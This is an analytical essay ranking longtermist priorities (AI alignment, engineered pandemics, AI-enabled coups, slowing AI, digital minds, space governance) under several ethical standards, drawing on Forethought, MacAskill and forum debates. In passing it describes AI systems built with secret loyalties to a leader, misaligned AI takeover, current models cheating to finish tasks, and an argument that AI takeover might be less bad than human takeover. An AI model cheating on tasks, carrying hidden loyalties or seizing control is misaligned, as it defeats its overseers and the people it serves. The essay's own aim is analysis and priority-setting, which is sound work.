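Preventing an engineered pandemic that would kill everyone leaves us with the same mix of possible futures we would have had without that threat. On the survival standard, this work is about as direct as it can be. But if any successor from Earth counts, the danger may be small. MacAskill puts the chance at less than 1% that an event by 2100 will stop life from Earth from ever reaching the stars, partly because another intelligent species would probably evolve. Another commenter asked whether he had allowed for mirror life (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or for weapons not yet invented.

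On the other standards, the pandemics that matter most are those that leave survivors, because they are far more likely than those that kill everyone. Forethought thinks democracy is more widespread today than we would expect if history ran again, so a world that had to rebuild might be less democratic. Survivors might also be less trusting and less open to moral argument.

Some of this work is good value even if we count only its effect on extinction. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) discusses a proposal to bring every country's health system up to the minimum that international regulations require, which more than half of countries did not meet. On most estimates of the risk, the proposal would save more lives per dollar in expectation than distributing bednets against malaria, even counting only the lives saved by making extinction less likely.

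For people focused on awful fates, Gloor's doubts about work on extinction apply here. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* points out that how extinction would happen also matters. Matthew Rendall, commenting on Hutchinson, noted that humans may be the best hope of relieving wild animals' suffering. For someone who thinks most wild animals' lives are bad, a pandemic that killed only humans could therefore be worse than a disaster that ended all sentient life.

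### Seizures of power

Forethought's summary of *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an institution, they could build secret loyalties into them, or a small group could have sole access to AI that can plan a coup or develop new weapons. Possible safeguards include AI that refuses to help with coups, security that restricts even senior executives, and armies that buy AI from several suppliers.

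This work makes lasting dictatorship less likely, but it does little to improve humanity's odds of survival, because people who seize power usually want other people around. A dictator might still make an AI takeover easier by handing increasing control to AI in order to stay in power. On the linear view, much depends on whose values guide the use of space. If the value of the future has a low ceiling, it mostly matters whether the regime treats people decently. For anyone trying to prevent awful fates, the worst case is a cruel ruler nobody can remove.

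This work is hard to weigh against alignment without judging which kind of takeover would be worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI systems will plausibly live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person, since current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. It concedes that more training for economic output could make them less nice. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better.

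Greenblatt agrees with them. He ranks a human dictator below democratic control but above human extinction. He ranks a misaligned AI takeover below the destruction of all life on Earth, because he thinks aliens might otherwise settle our part of space and would share more of his preferences than the AIs would. An AI that obeys whoever gives it orders reduces the risk of an AI takeover but could make a human takeover easier. That tradeoff may be worth making on Greenblatt's ranking, but it may not be if Forethought is right.

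### Slowing AI development

Slowing AI can make several bad outcomes less likely at once, because it gives alignment researchers more time and gives governments time to prevent coups and decide what to do about digital minds and space. Forethought suggests that a country with a large lead could pause without losing it, or that rivals could agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year. It compares the United States and China to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each would be tempted to cheat, but would have a reason to keep cooperating because the other would probably notice and could respond.

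Forethought also argues that a leading country should promise to share the benefits of AI, because a guaranteed 80% of very large benefits is much better than an 80% chance of all of them. This is true for a government that values each additional gain less than the last. A leader who valued every additional galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two, so the people who care most about the size of the future may be the hardest to persuade.

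Delay has a downside on every standard if another danger could strike in the meantime. It also means more deaths if superintelligence would cure diseases that are killing people now, and those deaths matter most to those who count only people alive today.

### Digital minds and space

Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, so laws about their status could decide how nearly everyone lives. These laws mostly affect how good the future is if humanity survives, and how much suffering it contains. They could also raise or lower the risk of takeover. An AI that earns wages and can expect decent treatment has less reason to rebel, but giving AIs too many rights too early could make humans more likely to lose control. Companies profit from owning AIs, so they have an incentive to train them not to ask for rights. If they do, a model's apparent contentment would be poor evidence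 that it is being treated well.

Rules for space affect who controls the future's resources. Within the solar system, a country or company could increase its energy supply about a billionfold and outgrow all its rivals without a war. Outside the solar system, the first claims might last indefinitely. Michelle Hutchinson is less sure. She tentatively expects later, faster probes to overtake earlier ones, but says a large speed-up in technological development could make a difference.

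Forethought suggests that new space laws could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. Few people would object today, because hardly anyone expects such journeys soon. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* replies that a treaty signed now could be a mistake if superintelligence would later help us write a better one.

A treaty that expires would reduce that danger. When countries founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, they signed interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join. But an expiry date also gives the most powerful country a chance to demand better terms, so temporary rules are safest if power is likely to be at least as evenly spread when they expire as when they were agreed.

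On the linear view, rules about who owns space and how they may use it are extremely important. If value has a low ceiling and good can offset bad, a few happy star systems are enough, and who gets the rest hardly matters. If good and bad have separate limits, a few cruel owners could ruin an otherwise excellent future, so it matters a great deal whether owners may create beings that suffer.

### How the seven kinds of work rank

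No source ranks all seven under every standard, so the ratings below are inferences from the arguments above, except for the two marked with an asterisk, which are based on Gloor's conclusions. The ratings reflect how much the work could matter if it succeeded, not how hard it is. The low-ceiling column assumes that good can offset bad.

| Work | Humans survive | Humans or a worthy successor survive | Share of value, linear | Share of value, low ceiling | No awful fates |
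|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning AI | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium* |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | High | High | Low | High | Low* |
| Preventing seizures of power | Low | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Slowing AI development | High | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Legal status of digital minds | Low | Low | High | Low | High |
| Rules for space | Low | Low | High | Low | Medium |
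| Less bad outcomes if alignment fails | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

Alignment gets only a medium rating on the linear view because other work could improve the future much more. If the risk of takeover is 10% and AI-controlled futures are worth nothing, eliminating that risk raises the expected value of the future by about 11%. If futures without takeover would otherwise reach a tenth of their potential, better decisions about space or digital minds could in principle make the future several times better. Someone who thinks the risk of takeover is 90% would rate alignment much higher, since eliminating that risk would make the expected value of the future ten times greater.

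Slowing AI, aligning it and preparing for failed alignment are the only kinds of work in the table with no low rating, so they suit people who are unsure which standard is right. The ratings for pandemic prevention and the legal status of digital minds depend most on the standard. If good and bad had separate limits, the ratings for digital minds and space under the low-ceiling standard would both become high.

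### When one standard's progress is another's loss

Putting AI development under central control could end a dangerous race, but it could also create a government nobody can remove. A world government that prevents bioterrorism presents a similar tradeoff, except that here both dangers come from AI. Forethought would prefer that a coalition of democracies, a global project, or one country in which several companies share power hold the lead.

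The exchange rate depends on the standard. Suppose central control moves *a* percentage points of probability from AI takeover to ordinary human control, and *b* points from ordinary human control to lasting autocracy. It makes the future better in expectation if

a × (h − t) > b × (h − d)

where h is the value of ordinary human control, t the value of an AI takeover and d the value of autocracy. The values in the next table are made up.

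| Standard | h | t | d | Cut in takeover risk needed for each extra point of autocracy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival, if takeover kills everyone | 1 | 0 | 1 | Any cut at all |
| Low ceiling, decent autocrats | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.125 points |
| Linear | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.8 points |
| Linear, but one autocracy in ten is awful, at −10 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.98 | 10.8 points |

Someone who cares only about human survival should accept central control if it reduces the risk of AI takeover at all. Someone who fears awful autocracies should reject it unless the risk of takeover falls by almost eleven times as much as the risk of autocracy rises. If AI takeovers were on average as bad as these autocracies, an equal fall would be enough. Whether humans or AIs would make worse rulers therefore matters as much here as the choice of standard.

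Helping democracies win the race to build advanced AI raises a similar conflict. Forethought lists this among the ways to stop autocracies from dominating the world, but also says that some such measures could feed an arms race. On the survival standard, the added risk of takeover might be too great to accept. Work that only prevents extinction raises a different conflict, because it keeps awful futures possible along with good ones. One voter in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) expected the far future to be bad on average and concluded that reducing extinction risk would make things worse.

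Some projects mostly avoid these conflicts. Strong security at AI companies makes it harder for rivals to steal models, and limits on executives' access make it harder to build secret loyalties into them. Better forecasting could give people more warning of pandemics, misaligned AI and coups. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argued for work on the character of AI systems. His reasons were that society is handing more decisions to AI and that a few companies decide how those systems use their discretion. He expects AI character to affect many of the largest problems, including concentration of power.

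Daniel Keys, commenting on Tremlett, was not surprised that the same work could help both survival and the quality of the future. A serious car crash is worth avoiding both because it might kill you and because you might survive with terrible injuries.

### How many kinds of work hold up?

The arguments for some of these seven kinds of work are stronger than for others. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish minimal from expansive longtermism. The minimal version holds that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct far more resources towards reducing a few technological dangers. It could be true even if spending 2% of the world's income used up the best opportunities, and even if the far future made no difference to most everyday decisions.

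According to the expansive version, there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, and effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly every decision. On this view, both claims will probably remain true for decades, even if more than half the world's income goes to improving the far future.

Greaves and Tarsney find the argument fairly robust mainly for work on technological existential risks. That category is broad, because better education and fewer wars between great powers could also reduce those risks. They find only a couple of plausible additions, such as investing money for future philanthropists and promoting space settlement.

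The effects of trying to improve values and institutions are very uncertain. People have been trying for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions, and there is no clear reason to expect any success to last. Estimates of these effects also depend heavily on personal judgment. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that we should perhaps start out fairly confident that any one choice barely changes the long-term odds, and let weak evidence shift that view only a little.

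Alignment and pandemic prevention clearly pass their test, and regulation that slows dangerous AI probably does too. Work on digital minds and space rules is harder to justify unless AI or space settlement could make early decisions permanent. That would provide the reason they find missing for expecting success to last. Preventing dictatorship is in between, because a permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe.

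Their most surprising candidate is promoting the settlement of space. Forethought would rather delay settlement until we have better rules, and people worried about awful fates have reason to want protections against suffering in place first. On the linear view, a delay of a few decades loses little value compared with what a permanent improvement in how civilisation uses the stars would add, so Forethought has the better case if anyone can write better rules.

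Forethought's standard for a grand challenge, a change of at least 0.1% in the future's expected value, is more inclusive. If the chance of survival is 80% and F is 10%, a 0.1% improvement is equivalent to raising the chance of survival to 80.08% or F to 10.01%. On the linear view, decisions in all seven areas could plausibly meet this standard. However, it doesn't rank these decisions by priority or measure how much one person could influence them.

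The standard also works badly when the expected value of the future is close to zero because good and bad nearly cancel out. Even a trivial decision can then change that value by more than 0.1%. Someone who expects this would need to set the cut-off as an amount of value instead of a percentage.

### Why longtermists talk less about extinction

Hutchinson observed in May 2026 that longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, had shifted their focus away from extinction over the previous few years. Many now concentrate on dangers they don't expect to kill everyone, especially extreme concentrations of power. Tobias Häberli of Pivotal, which runs research fellowships, agreed that this had happened in the past two years. But he remembered more discussion of positive visions for the future a decade ago, and thought the focus on extinction had been unusually strong just before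 the shift.

Hutchinson gives three reasons that could justify the change:

- Alignment looks more promising than it did. Current models usually understand what people want from a short, vague request, and when they misbehave their goals are often easy to recognise, as when they cheat to finish a task.
- AI has improved steadily and fairly fast. That gives ambitious people time to see how useful it would be to control superintelligence, but may not give governments time to prepare.
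- The US government is in worse shape than people expected it to be at this point. It is unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

All three are changes in forecasts rather than in ethics. But someone who cared only about survival and became less worried about alignment would have more reason to switch to preventing pandemics than to preventing dictatorship. Switching to preventing dictatorship makes sense for people who want the future to achieve a large share of its attainable value, who fear awful fates, or who count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

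Hutchinson also suspects that some of the causes of this shift aren't good reasons for it. The upheaval on OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power at AI companies more vivid, American politics became more divided, and many of the new people working on AI safety don't share longtermists' interest in the distant future. Concentration of power is a concern that both they and longtermists can agree on. She now gives non-extinction risks somewhat more weight, but worries that she is partly following the crowd.

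She mainly doubts whether anything except extinction has predictable effects over the very long term. Ben Millwood replied that preventing extinction has a vast effect only if the danger is high now and later falls to almost nothing. People who believe this usually expect space settlement to make humanity safe, because no single disaster could reach everyone across such distances. But the same distances could protect a civilisation's ideas and social structures from change. Millwood accepted that someone could still reasonably think extinction is special, but by his argument they would need to explain why settlement would preserve the species and not its institutions.

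### What the 2025 debate asked

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on the statement that extra effort does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Tremlett asked voters to consider where the next talented person or funder with no preference would do the most good. "Our" referred to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, as it did in that week's symposium. Increasing the value of futures also included preventing terrible ones, such as permanent rule by an immortal dictator.

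These definitions count most AI safety work as improving futures where we survive, and voters handled that differently. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention and voted against the statement, because some intelligent life from Earth would continue in most AI catastrophes. William Kiely agreed fairly strongly, but he ignored the definition, under which "we" would survive even if AI killed all humans. A person's vote was therefore a poor guide to which work they favoured.

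Other voters in Tremlett's thread disagreed about what people can achieve. Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Derek Shiller thought people in general already worry about extinction, but few are considering how to reach a worthwhile future through the arrival of AGI.

A forum user called jackva objected to holding the debate at all, arguing that settling the question would change little because few projects fall predictably on one side. jackva also argued that publicly debating whether to trade off extinction risk against other goals could drive away allies. The first objection is convincing for most alignment work, but weaker for stockpiling protective equipment or drafting rules for distant galaxies, which score very differently in the table above.

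*Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* proposed debating whether a world where AI goes well for humans would, by default, also go well for other sentient beings. The answer matters little if the standard is human survival, but a great deal if the standard is achieving a share of the possible value or avoiding awful fates.

### What people fund and build

MacAskill asked people at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026 to rank nine causes for a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned AI second. Biological risk came fifth, AI character sixth, AI wellbeing and rights seventh, and space governance last. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they probably weren't typical.

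If the respondents had judged causes only by how much is at stake on the linear view, they would probably have ranked space governance far higher. They may have doubted that anyone can influence space governance yet, or they may not hold the linear view.

Spending differs considerably from the survey results. MacAskill estimates that, within effective altruism and AI safety, 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour goes to AI safety as to preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. He thinks the recent shift is partly a correction. The ratio doesn't show that donors hold the survival standard, because AI safety also does fairly well by the other standards and, as the older field, has had more time to build organisations.

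Individual organisations are easier to match to a standard. In 2026 Pivotal announced a biodefence fellowship that Häberli described as more focused on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects. Forethought works mainly on how good the future will be if humanity survives. Its *William MacAskill* page lists 2026 essays on AI character, preparing for AGI and moral public goods. Longview Philanthropy, which Greaves and Tarsney quote, named longtermism as a core value in 2021 and said our future could be "extraordinarily good or inordinately bad", a view that fits all three standards.

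AI companies are harder to classify. According to Hutchinson, OpenAI and DeepMind emphasised keeping the world safe when they began, but a company holding any of the standards could say that. Anthropic has hired staff to work on AI welfare, and Forethought encourages other companies to do the same. That work would matter little to a company concerned only with human survival, but a company might also do it out of concern for how it treats its models today.
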